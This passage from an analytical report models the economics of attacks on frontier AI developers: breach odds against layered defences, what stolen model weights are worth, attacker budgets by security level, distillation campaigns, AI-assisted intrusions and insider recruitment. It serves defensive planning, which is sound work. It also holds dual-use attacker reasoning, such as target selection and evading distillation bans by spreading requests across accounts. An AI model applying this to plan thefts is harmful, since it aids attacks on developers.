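Lohn then considers attackers who learn. Once an attacker breaks a defence, it stays broken for that attacker until the defender notices the attack and repairs everything. Suppose there are 15 defences, each takes an average of 20 attempts to break, and the defender has a 5% chance of noticing each attempt. Twenty attempts means 19 failures and then a success. Lohn's formula counts the failures, so the attacker has to go unnoticed 15 × 19 = 285 times. The chance of this is 0.95²⁸⁵, or about 1 in 2.2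 million. With 100,000 attackers, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − (1 − 0.95²⁸⁵)^100,000 ≈ 4.4%.

Doubling the number of attackers raises this to 8.6%, while adding a sixteenth defence lowers it to 1.7%.

This result is too optimistic because the formula gives every attacker the average number of attempts. Some attackers will be lucky and break a defence on the first or second try, and with 100,000 attackers, the outcome depends on the luckiest. If each attempt has a 5% chance of breaking a defence, an attacker gets past that defence unnoticed about 51% of the time. The chance of getting past all 15 defences is then about 1 in 22,000, so at least one attacker will almost certainly succeed. The table compares the two calculations for 100,000 attackers.

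| Independent defences | Chance of a breach, average attempts | Chance of a breach, allowing for luck |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.7% | Over 99.9% |
| 12 | 57% | Over 99.9% |
| 14 | 11% | Over 99.9% |
| 15 | 4.4% | 98.8% |
| 20 | 0.03% | 15% |
| 22 | 0.005% | 4.1% |

Lohn's main conclusion still holds, because seven more layers of defence bring the risk back below 5%. The defender needs three more layers to offset a tenfold rise in the number of attackers by the first calculation, and four by the second. But a defender who relied on the figure of 15 would be badly exposed.

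The defences also have to be independent. Suppose six of the 15 rely on the same login system, and one flaw in it gets an attacker past all six. Those six then count as one defence, which leaves ten, and even Lohn's more favourable formula gives a 99.7% chance of a breach. If only two share a flaw, 14 remain and the chance is 11%. If there is a 2% chance that attackers find a flaw common to every layer, the total risk with 15 defences is about 6%, and adding more similar layers can't bring it below 2%.

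Detection matters just as much. The NCSC says that current AI hacking tools are noisy and easy to detect, but warns that future ones may not be. If the chance that defenders notice each attempt falls from 5% to 2.5%, a breach of the 15 defences becomes almost certain by either calculation.

The model can also give the target value at which an attacker breaks even. Suppose each attacker is a software agent whose campaign costs $168, as on AISI's range. With 15 defences, one success takes an average of 2.2 million campaigns, so the target would have to be worth about $375 million. Allowing for luck, it would have to be worth only $3.8 million, and less if campaigns that the defender stops early cost less than $168. With 22 defences, the break-even value is about $400 million, even allowing for luck.

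## Estimate the effort aimed at frontier AI developers

An estimate for a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI needs a value for the stolen model weights and a chance of stealing them. Nobody has measured most of the inputs:

| Input | Figure | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of developing a frontier model | Hundreds of millions to billions of dollars | Reported |
| Lag of downloadable models behind closed ones | Four to seven months | Measured, on cyber tasks only |
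| Price of running a large model | Under half a cent per 1,000 tokens in 2024 | Reported estimate |
| Value to a state of one month's use | $833 million | Assumed |
| Security of Anthropic and OpenAI | At or just below SL3 | Reported |
| Chance that a $10 million operation succeeds | 1% to 50% | Assumed |

### What stolen weights are worth

A model's development cost is a better guide to the value of its weights than the developer's revenue, but only for a thief who would otherwise have to pay that cost. Revenue is a poor guide because a thief who copies the model doesn't get the customers.

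Write A for the cost of getting the same ability in some other way, d for the number of months that takes, b for the monthly benefit of having the ability, and r for the monthly cost of running the model. Stealing the weights saves the thief A and brings the benefit d months sooner, so the weights are worth at most

A + d·(b − r).

If there are several other ways, the one with the lowest total sets the limit.

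RAND estimated that running a leading model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write. At that price, a state that processed a trillion tokens a day would pay up to $150 million a month. It would also need enough chips, which may be harder to get than the money, and the model's architecture, the structure that the weights fit into. RAND considers the architecture harder to protect than the weights, though, and a thief might be able to infer it from them.

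For the monthly benefit, a high benchmark is Slayton's rough estimate that the United States and Iran each valued Iran's nuclear programme at $10 billion a year, or $833 million a month. If a state valued a frontier model as highly, after paying to run it, the limits would be:

| Other way to get the ability | Cost | Months | Most the stolen weights could be worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train an equally good model | $2 billion | 18 | $17 billion |
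| Wait for an equally good downloadable model | 0 | 6 | $5 billion |
| Distil the model | $50 million | 3 | $2.55 billion |

The costs and times for training and distillation (training one model on the outputs of another) are assumptions. Distillation sets the limit only if the copy is as good as the original. Otherwise, the limit is $5 billion.

The development cost has little effect on the limit. Georgakopoulos (2026), in *Σοβαρά κενά κυβερνοασφάλειας στα μοντέλα AI των OpenAI και Anthropic*, writes that the most advanced systems take billions of dollars of investment. But doubling the $2 billion in the first row wouldn't change the limit, because waiting for a downloadable model would still be cheaper. Each extra month of waiting adds $833 million to the limit, which ranges from $3.3 billion to $5.8 billion across the lags AISI measured. Even these figures are too high, because the stolen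 model's advantage shrinks as downloadable models improve.

A thief who keeps access to the company can gain much more. If a state could copy every new model for two years, it would have a frontier model for all 24 months, worth up to $20 billion at the same monthly value. The analyst should therefore separately estimate the value of a single theft and the value of lasting access.

### The largest justified budget

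By the profit condition, these are the largest budgets that a single attempt could justify:

| Value of the weights | 1% chance | 10% chance | 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $1 million | $10 million | $50 million |
| $1 billion | $10 million | $100 million | $500 million |
| $10 billion | $100 million | $1 billion | $5 billion |

An OC5 operation that costs $1 billion, RAND's maximum, breaks even if it has a 10% chance of stealing weights worth $10 billion. If the weights are worth $5 billion, it needs a 20% chance. An OC4 operation, which costs up to $10 million, needs at most a 0.2% chance to break even on weights worth $5 billion.

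The budgets in the grid are ceilings, and an attacker who wants the largest profit will often spend less. If $1 billion buys a 10% chance at a $10 billion prize, the most profitable amount to spend under the simple success function is about $496 million. Spending that much gives a 5% chance of success and an average profit of only $13 million, so the attack is barely worth attempting.

### Security levels and the December 2026 ratings

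Each of RAND's five security levels includes the measures of the levels below it:

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Ordinary cloud security, access controls and logs |
| SL2 | Most opportunistic professionals | Weights stored only on servers, with a log of every sensitive interaction |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Few people with access, interfaces that make copying hard, two independent layers of security |
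| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber powers | Isolated storage, hardware that limits how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network with strictly limited outside connections |

The SL4 limit on how fast data can leave works because the weights are so large. If they take up two terabytes and the hardware lets out at most ten gigabytes a day, copying them out takes at least 200 days, which gives the defender time to notice the theft.

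On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were at or just below RAND's SL3. The newspaper got the ratings from two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify the story (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Anthropic objects that RAND made the assessments without access to the company's internal systems.

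This objection has some merit, because outsiders can't easily see who has access to the weights or how a company monitors its staff. RAND says that judging which real systems meet its requirements is challenging and even controversial. Anthropic may therefore be better protected against criminals than the rating suggests.

The objection matters much less for states. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blog's summary of the company's own report, explains that Anthropic designed its protections to stop criminals, activists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states that use new chains of undisclosed flaws. Anthropic adds that no frontier developer currently meets the standard needed to stop those attackers. A company that leaves them out of scope is unlikely to be at SL4, whatever the reviewers missed. According to Anthropic (2026), its policy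 had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" until May 2025.

The ratings also fit a guess in *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and approaching SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4. Moving to higher levels will be slow. Rosen thinks developers need to isolate their systems, restrict employees' access and tighten control of suppliers, but Mehta (2026) notes in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* that these measures could delay their work on new models. In TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, one of the report's authors warns that dozens of data centres may be impossible to upgrade to the necessary level.

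### From a security level to a chance of success

The analyst can't get a percentage from any of this. RAND's experts scored how feasible 38 kinds of attack were for each grade of attacker, but they assumed the target was an average technology company at SL1. They judged eight of the 38 likely to be feasible only for OC4 or OC5 operations, so a developer that can stop criminals may still be vulnerable to those eight.

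The analyst has to try a range of chances instead. This table uses the simple success function and a $5 billion prize:

| Chance that $10 million succeeds | Best effort | Chance of success at that effort |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $84 million | 99.7% |
| 10% | $376 million | 98% |
| 1% | $1.6 billion | 80% |
| 0.1% | 0 | 0 |

A developer that improves from the second row to the third should expect attackers to spend four times as much. It is still safer, especially because the attacker's best effort now exceeds an OC5 operation's maximum budget of $1 billion, which gives a 63% chance of success. To deter this attacker entirely, the developer has to reduce a $10 million operation's chance of success to below 0.2%.

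The high chances in the last column probably overstate the defender's risk, because a second team may fail for the same reason as the first.

### Criminals

A criminal who stole model weights would struggle to sell them. A legitimate company would risk prosecution by buying them, and few other buyers have the chips to run them. The first buyer could resell copies at almost no cost, and a downloadable model might match the stolen one within months. Criminals who only want to use AI for hacking can already choose between cheap open models and illegally resold access to closed ones.

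The remaining way for criminals to profit from stolen weights is extortion. Suppose a gang demands $50 million not to publish the weights, and there is a 10% chance that the developer pays. The theft is then worth $5 million on average. An OC3 operation, the kind major criminal groups can run, may cost $1 million, so it needs a 20% chance of success to break even. SL3 is supposed to make such operations fail, so criminals should spend little on stealing weights and more on the developer's customer data, payment systems and user accounts, which they can exploit as they would any other company's.

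A state-backed buyer would reverse this prediction. If a government secretly offered $200 million for the weights, the same $1 million operation would break even with a 0.5% chance of success. The Russian broker's purchase of the exploit components Peter Williams stole is a precedent for attack tools, though not for weights.

Cheaper attacks could also make extortion profitable. With a 10% chance of success, extortion brings in $500,000 per attempt on average. The gang loses money if the attempt costs $1 million but makes $400,000 if AI cuts the cost to $100,000. Because the gain from extortion is so uncertain, the analyst should watch for a developer paying a large ransom, which would raise other gangs' estimates of that gain.

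### Rival firms

For a rival that already trains its own models, stolen weights are mainly a way to save time. Suppose it is three months behind, and each month is worth $100 million after running costs. The weights are then worth at most $300 million. If the rival could instead cut the gap to one month by spending $20 million on distillation, they are worth at most $120 million, which is the value of the remaining month plus the distillation cost saved. At a 10% chance of success, the rival could justify spending up to $12 million on the theft.

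The risk of punishment can easily outweigh this. If there is a 20% chance that the victim discovers and proves the theft, and the resulting lawsuits, prosecutions and lost customers would cost the rival $1 billion, the expected loss is $200 million. Even if the operation cost nothing, it would be profitable only if the chance of being caught were below 1.2%. A rival subject to the courts of the developer's country should therefore spend nothing on breaking in to steal weights, and should use distillation or recruitment instead.

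The research methods behind a model may also be a better target than the model, since the rival could apply them to its own future models. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that such insights are spread across code, documents and people's memories, and that someone can pass some of them on in a short conversation. If a developer protects only its weights, an attacker may be able to steal its methods with less effort.

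The prediction depends most on the punishment. If the rival's government protects it from punishment, the $12 million budget becomes realistic, and that is more than the maximum for an OC4 operation.

It also depends on distillation remaining possible. CyberScoop reports that Anthropic claims seven labs based in China have distilled its models since February. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic expects the incentive to steal weights to grow as it makes distillation harder and checks its customers more strictly. In the example, blocking distillation altogether would raise the limit from $120 million back to $300 million and the justified budget from $12 million to $30 million. Developers should plan for this increase, but it doesn't justify permitting distillation.

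Outsiders can't distil a model that they can't query. Anthropic described such a model in August, an unreleased "Model 2" that was somewhat more capable than its best released model. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that staff used it heavily for coding and other work. A rival that wants a model like this has one fewer alternative to stealing it, so the analyst should estimate the value of the company's best model, whether or not it has been released.

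### States

States have the most to gain from stealing a model, because they can use it for purposes that no customer would pay for. Anthropic gives military drones and surveillance as examples, though it warns that an authoritarian state may also secretly train such a model itself. The company also can't monitor how stolen weights are used or block the people using them.

If the weights are worth $5 billion to a state, even a 1% chance of stealing them is worth $50 million, five times the maximum budget of an OC4 operation. The leading cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year. Unless they have 100 better uses for those operations, the analyst should predict that every state that values the weights this highly and lacks an equal model will run at least one against each leading developer.

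An OC5 operation is harder to justify. If an OC4 operation has a 10% chance of success, upgrading it to the full OC5 budget costs another $990 million and must raise the chance to about 30% to be worthwhile. The state might do better to repeat the OC4 operation. Ten independent attempts with a 10% chance each would cost $100 million and give a 65% chance that at least one succeeds. We should therefore expect a state to run repeated OC4 operations against a developer near SL3, and to use OC5 only if they fail or the prize grows.

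Few states could afford the larger operation. RAND cites an estimate that North Korea spends $400 million to $800 million a year on cyber operations. A $1 billion operation spread over three years would take 42% to 83% of that each year, compared with about 9% of the $3.7 billion that the US Department of Defense budgeted for cyber operations in 2020. Skilled staff may be a tighter limit than money. The director of the FBI implied that China had more than 175,000 hackers, so 1,000 of them would be less than 0.6% of the total, but few may have the expertise that OC5 requires.

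Several assumptions could change the prediction for states:

- **Lasting access.** If the operation would deliver every new model for two years, the $20 billion prize justifies a full OC5 budget at a 5% chance of success.
- **A short lag.** If downloadable models were only one month behind, the weights would be worth at most $833 million, and a $1 billion operation would lose money even if it were certain to succeed. An OC4 operation would still pay at a 1.2% chance.
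- **No computing power.** A state that can't run the model gains almost nothing from a copy, unless it can trade it to an ally.
- **A use that can't wait.** The monthly value is too low if a few weeks with the model would bring a large, permanent gain.

Encryption may be one such use. According to Faisal, the US National Security Agency warned on 2 December that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies were a significant threat to cryptographic systems. The agency also says that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later. A state that stole these discoveries, or a model able to repeat them, might read years of stored messages at once. A description of the method might be enough, even without the model's weights. The theft would become less useful for reading new messages as companies replaced their encryption, but replacing it wouldn't protect the messages already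 collected.

### Which developer draws the effort

For a state that needs only one frontier model, one developer's weights are a close substitute for another's. The next table shows five invented developers. Each month's lead over downloadable models is again worth $833 million, and the chances of success are for a $10 million operation.

| Developer | Months ahead of downloadable models | Value of the weights | Chance of success | Average gain |
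|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | $5.8 billion | 10% | $583 million |
| B | 6 | $5 billion | 18% | $900 million |
| C | 6 | $5 billion | 12% | $600 million |
| D | 3 | $2.5 billion | 28% | $700 million |
| E | 1 | $0.8 billion | 60% | $500 million |

The state attacks B, even though A has the best model and E has the weakest security. Among A, B and C, whose models are nearly equal, B is the least protected. If attempts are independent, B is also the best target for a second operation after the first fails. But if failures lowered the attacker's estimated chance of success against B below 14%, D would become the better target.

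With the same security, A becomes the best target once it is 10.8 months ahead of downloadable models, which puts it nearly five months ahead of B. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, writes that Model 2 was about a month of progress ahead on one of Anthropic's indexes, though he guesses the real lead was larger. A one-month lead would not make A the best target in this example. A company that hides its best model may draw less effort from attackers than one that advertises it.

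Anthropic and OpenAI have the same December rating, so the ratings can't show which is more like B. A small, invisible difference in security could determine which of them a state with only one team attacks. A state with many teams would probably attack both, since it doesn't know which is weaker either. The safest assumption for a developer near the frontier is that it could be the main target.

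If B alone halves its chance of being robbed, to 9%, the state switches to D and the state's average gain falls from $900 million to $700 million. If all five developers halve theirs, the state stays with B and gains only $450 million on average. This is an argument for a common standard, but $450 million is still 45 times the cost of the operation, so the standard would have to cut the chances much further before this state stopped trying. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) recommends security roughly in line with SL4 across the industry for models with the most dangerous abilities. The company doesn't commit to following that recommendation alone because, it says, the overall risk depends on every developer, and a careful one could fall behind while others continued with weak protection.

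## Compare the estimate with attacks on AI developers

The estimate predicts that rival firms will mostly distil models instead of stealing them, that criminals will go after a developer's business data, and that states will run repeated OC4 operations to get the weights. The public record supports the first prediction, although this is a weak test because the estimate already took distillation into account. The best evidence on the second comes from security researchers who broke in without criminal intent. There is almost no public evidence on the third.

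### Distillation in place of theft

In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies write that these firms have collected billions of tokens through millions of requests since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies also call distillation the core of the firms' AI development strategy.

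The agencies' summary says that development times were much shorter and training costs lower, but it doesn't quantify the savings. The agencies also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the true cost of distilled data. But DeepSeek may have paid little for that data. At $15 per million tokens, ten billion tokens cost $150,000, or less than 3% of $5.6 million. The published figure leaves out a larger amount, which is what the data would have cost to produce without another developer's model.

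Some of the advisory's details are doubtful. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 more than six months after R1 came out. The agencies may mean later versions of DeepSeek's models.

*US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reports that China has threatened "countermeasures" if the United States tries to constrain Chinese AI models. OpenAI has blamed people working for Moonshot for part of a campaign in July. *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) notes that OpenAI published no technical evidence for this accusation and that CyberScoop had asked Moonshot for comment.

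It is also unclear how much the firms gained. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, points out that the improvement from a distillation campaign is hard for outsiders to measure and probably varies from lab to lab. The agencies write that Moonshot trained Kimi-K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. A later Kimi model matched a five-month-old closed model on some of AISI's cyber tests, but nobody outside Moonshot knows how much of that came from distillation rather than its own research.

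### Whether distillation is scalable

Herley's test is based on how an attack's cost grows with the number of targets. A distiller may have only one target, so it makes more sense to ask how the cost grows with the amount of output collected. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), the copied model's abilities depend partly on how many outputs the attacker obtains and partly on the computing power available for training.

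Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) has the best public figures on volume. Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, or about 670 exchanges per account. If each exchange costs three cents in tokens and each account costs $20, the total is $960,000, or six cents per exchange.

Suppose the attackers also spend $1 million on software and staff. Collecting 16 million exchanges then costs $1.96 million, and collecting 32 million costs $2.92 million. The ratio of these costs is 1.49, about halfway between the ratios for a purely mass attack and a purely targeted one. For 160 million and 320 million exchanges, the ratio is 1.91. Distillation therefore becomes less scalable as it grows, even though no person has to work on each exchange.

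Defenders can raise the cost per exchange by banning accounts. 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes OpenAI banning thousands to tens of thousands of coordinated accounts a week. If bans cut the life of an account to a tenth, the accounts for 16 million exchanges would cost $4.8 million instead of $480,000. That isn't much for a company that can train large models. In the earlier example of a rival firm, each month of delay cost $100 million, so even a two-week delay would cost it more than ten times as much as the extra accounts.

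OpenAI needed about four weeks to stop the July campaign. According to Johnson, it first noticed low-level activity on 1 July, counted 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, and fully disrupted the operation on 28 July, when there were 15,000 suspicious users. The counts for 24 and 25 July average four prompts per user, compared with 670 exchanges per account in Anthropic's case. The two figures cover different lengths of time, but they are consistent with attackers spreading their requests across more accounts to avoid detection.

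The attackers in that campaign wanted the model's hidden reasoning, which OpenAI withholds from the final answer. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) summarises an OpenAI experiment in which models trained on exact reasoning outperformed models trained on summaries of it. In OpenAI's own tests, attempts to extract earlier reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time with GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time with GPT-6.2 Astra.

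At six cents per attempt, a million successful extractions would have cost about $111,000 before the change and $30 million after it. The change had a much larger effect than the bans, but real attackers may find methods that OpenAI didn't test, and they can still train on the summaries. O'Shei objects that paying customers also lose useful information, because the hidden reasoning often contains the first sign that an AI agent is going wrong.

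### What only theft can provide

A distilled copy lowers the value of stolen weights even if it isn't as good as the original. In the earlier estimate, a frontier model was worth $833 million a month to a state, which could wait six months for an equally good downloadable model. Without distillation, the weights are worth $5 billion. With distillation, the state can get part of that benefit another way, so the weights are worth less:

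| Distilled copy | Cost of distillation | Months until the copy is ready | Value of the stolen weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| As useful as the original | $50 million | 3 | $2.55 billion |
| 80% as useful | $50 million | 3 | $3.05 billion |
| 50% as useful | $50 million | 3 | $3.8 billion |
| 80% as useful, with better defences against distillation | $500 million | 5 | $4.83 billion |

Better defences against distillation raise the value of the weights by $1.78 billion, the difference between the second and last rows. For a theft with a 1% chance of success, the largest justified budget rises from about $31 million to $48 million.

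Some benefits come only from theft. A thief gets the full model immediately, even if the developer has never released it, and can use it unobserved. The weights may also reveal some of the research ideas behind the model, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note. These benefits matter most to a state that wants to use the model in secret.

Large distillation campaigns are also weak evidence that the six firms don't already have the weights. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that they have them. If firms with stolen weights would still run such campaigns 30% of the time, and firms without them 90% of the time, that estimate should fall to about 8%. But a firm that stole last year's model might still want to distil this year's, and a state that stole the weights might not share them with private companies.

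### Two low-budget intrusions

Hacktron, a small security firm, broke into OpenAI's systems with the help of a Claude model. CBS News' *AI security experts say they used Claude to hack ChatGPT* quotes the firm as saying it got from the first discovery to OpenAI's code repository in less than 72 hours. Three researchers did the work. *Researchers used Claude to hack OpenAI* (Bradbury, 2026) reports that they avoided viewing sensitive information and proved their access by proposing a harmless change to the software. OpenAI fixed its part of the problem about 14 hours after their report and paid them $6,500.

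If all three researchers had worked for the full 72 hours at $150 an hour, their time would have cost $32,400. This is more than RAND's maximum for an OC2 operation and about 3% of its maximum for OC3. The $32,400 leaves out the cost of running the model and of any earlier searches that found nothing. Hacktron had started looking for flaws at frontier AI developers a few months before, and an attacker's average cost has to include unsuccessful searches.

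The case fits the calculation for AI-assisted attacks, including the warning about sudden jumps in ability. Claude Opus 4.8 found a flaw but couldn't produce a reliable exploit for it. After Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, the researchers had a working exploit overnight. The flaw also affected dozens of other online services, so a criminal could have spread the cost of the exploit over many targets.

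In October, the startup Cathedral reported that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. They got in through third-party software, according to *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026). *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that the systems were for sales, human resources and IT, and that Anthropic confirmed limited access. The data included meeting notes, pay and job offer details, and internal messages, according to *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (AiSeek, 2026).

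Anthropic replied that its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral's report and that it had closed the access the same day. It also accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules of Anthropic's bug bounty programme. Cathedral said it had followed research standards. Neither company has published the cost of the attack. In AISI's tests, GPT-6.2 Astra cost about $11 an hour to run, so running one agent for 12 hours at that rate would cost about $130.

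Hacktron reached a code repository but not model weights, and Anthropic says Cathedral reached neither source code nor weights. Developers have good reason to protect their weights better than their sales records, so a cheap break-in elsewhere in the company is only weak evidence about the cost of stealing a model.

An analyst should still adjust the estimate a little. Suppose the analyst thinks a $10 million operation against the weights is equally likely to have a 1% or a 10% chance of success. If two intrusions like these are twice as likely when the chance is 10%, the probability of the 10% case rises to two in three, and the average chance of success rises from 5.5% to 7%.

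The two intrusions also support the prediction that criminals will find a developer's business data easier to reach than its weights. But Hacktron and Cathedral are security companies, and breaking into a famous AI developer is good publicity for them, so they did not need to make money from what they found. A criminal gang would still have had to turn salary records or code into cash.

### Insiders and recruiters

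In January 2026, a US jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Ding had copied confidential documents about the chips and software in Google's AI supercomputers while secretly working with Chinese technology companies. The documents did not include model weights, but they could have helped a rival train its own models. Ding already had access to them, so the main deterrent was the risk of punishment, as in Schechter and Smith's account of insiders.

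In a second case, which is still open, police arrested an OpenAI engineer in October 2026 on accusations of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested...* (2026). OpenAI found no sign that anyone had accessed model weights, and the engineer has pleaded not guilty. If the accusation is true, someone was willing to risk prison just to record conversations.

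AI companies are responding by hiring people with intelligence experience and restricting access within their offices. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Financial Times investigation which found that OpenAI had hired from the CIA, and that Anthropic had recruited from US intelligence agencies for roles that include monitoring its own staff. OpenAI uses turnstiles and tented areas to separate parts of its offices. Meta keeps its main AI lab in a building that even senior vice-presidents need permission to enter.

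These measures show that the companies take the threat seriously, but not how much effort attackers make. Anthropic was more specific in the filing before its stock market listing, where it told investors that people seeking jobs under false identities have been targeting it and that it expects this to continue. A spy hired this way costs a state little, because the developer pays the salary.

Recruiting existing staff is hard on a large scale. Suppose 2% of the employees that a foreign service approaches agree to help, and 10% of those who refuse report the approach. If the service approaches five people, it has about a 10% chance of recruiting someone and a 40% chance of being reported. If it approaches 50, the chances rise to 64% and 99%. A service that fears exposure will therefore choose a few promising people and spend more on each.

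### Ideas that can leave in a conversation

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified 44 ways an attacker could obtain research ideas. The experts they consulted rated attacks through people, such as recruiting employees or drawing them into conversation, as highly feasible for every grade of attacker from OC1 to OC5. Even an amateur, for example, may overhear something useful at a conference.

The ideas behind a model can be worth as much as the model itself. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite research on language models from 2012 to 2023, which found that better methods halved the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months. At that rate, a developer whose methods are a year out of date needs about 2.8 times as much computing power for the same performance. Stealing the year's improvements would cut the cost of a $2 billion training run to about $700 million.

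The real saving would be smaller, because researchers publish many of their ideas and rivals discover others themselves. If the thief gained only three months of progress, the saving on the same run would be about $460 million.

The main method Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give for limiting leaks is to divide research into compartments, so that fewer people know a complete method. This is probably one purpose of OpenAI's tents and Meta's restricted building. To resist the most capable states, a developer might also need isolated facilities, thorough vetting, and limits on travel and communication, all of which would slow its research.

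The estimate for weights therefore leaves out some of the effort attackers spend on a developer. A rival or state that can get a method from one employee for $1 million may never start a $10 million operation against the weights.

### What the lack of confirmed thefts shows

No frontier developer appears to have publicly confirmed that an attacker stole the weights of one of its leading closed models. The best-known leak, of Meta's LLaMA in 2023, involved weights that Meta had already shared with outside researchers.

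How much this should reassure an analyst depends on the chance that the public would know about a theft. Write π for the analyst's initial probability that a theft has happened and r for the chance that the public would have learned of it by now. If the public has heard of no theft, the probability becomes

π(1 − r) ÷ (1 − πr).

The chance r is the developer's detection rate multiplied by the chance that a detected theft becomes public. For states, suppose π is 40%, which is roughly the chance that at least one of five independent operations succeeds if each has a 10% chance. For a criminal gang that steals weights for extortion, suppose π is 10%. The gang would probably announce its own theft, so r doesn't depend much on the developer.

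| Thief | Developer detects the theft | A detected theft becomes public | Public would know (r) | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | 30% | 33% | 10% | 40% | 38% |
| State | 90% | 50% | 45% | 40% | 27% |
| State | 90% | 90% | 81% | 40% | 11% |
| Extortion gang | – | – | 90% | 10% | 1% |

The lack of confirmed thefts is therefore good evidence that no gang has stolen weights for extortion, and it fits the prediction that criminals will spend little on stealing them. For states, the first row is probably the most realistic. As RAND's experts suggested, few well-resourced state attacks become public, and a state that wants to use a model in secret has no reason to reveal the theft. An analyst who thought there was a 40% chance of a theft should still put it close to 40%.

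Future silence may be more informative, at least in Anthropic's case. The company listed its shares in November 2026, and US rules require listed companies to disclose material cyber incidents, although the government can allow a delay for national security. Silence could still mean that the company hadn't noticed a theft.

The prediction that states will run repeated OC4 operations is even harder to check, because it also covers failed attempts, which developers have less reason to disclose. Developers could make it easier to check by publishing how many intrusions they have blocked, how far each got and which they attribute to states. If a developer with good detection found no OC4 attempts by states over several years, the analyst should lower the estimate of what its weights are worth to a state, or conclude that states have found an easier way to get what they want.
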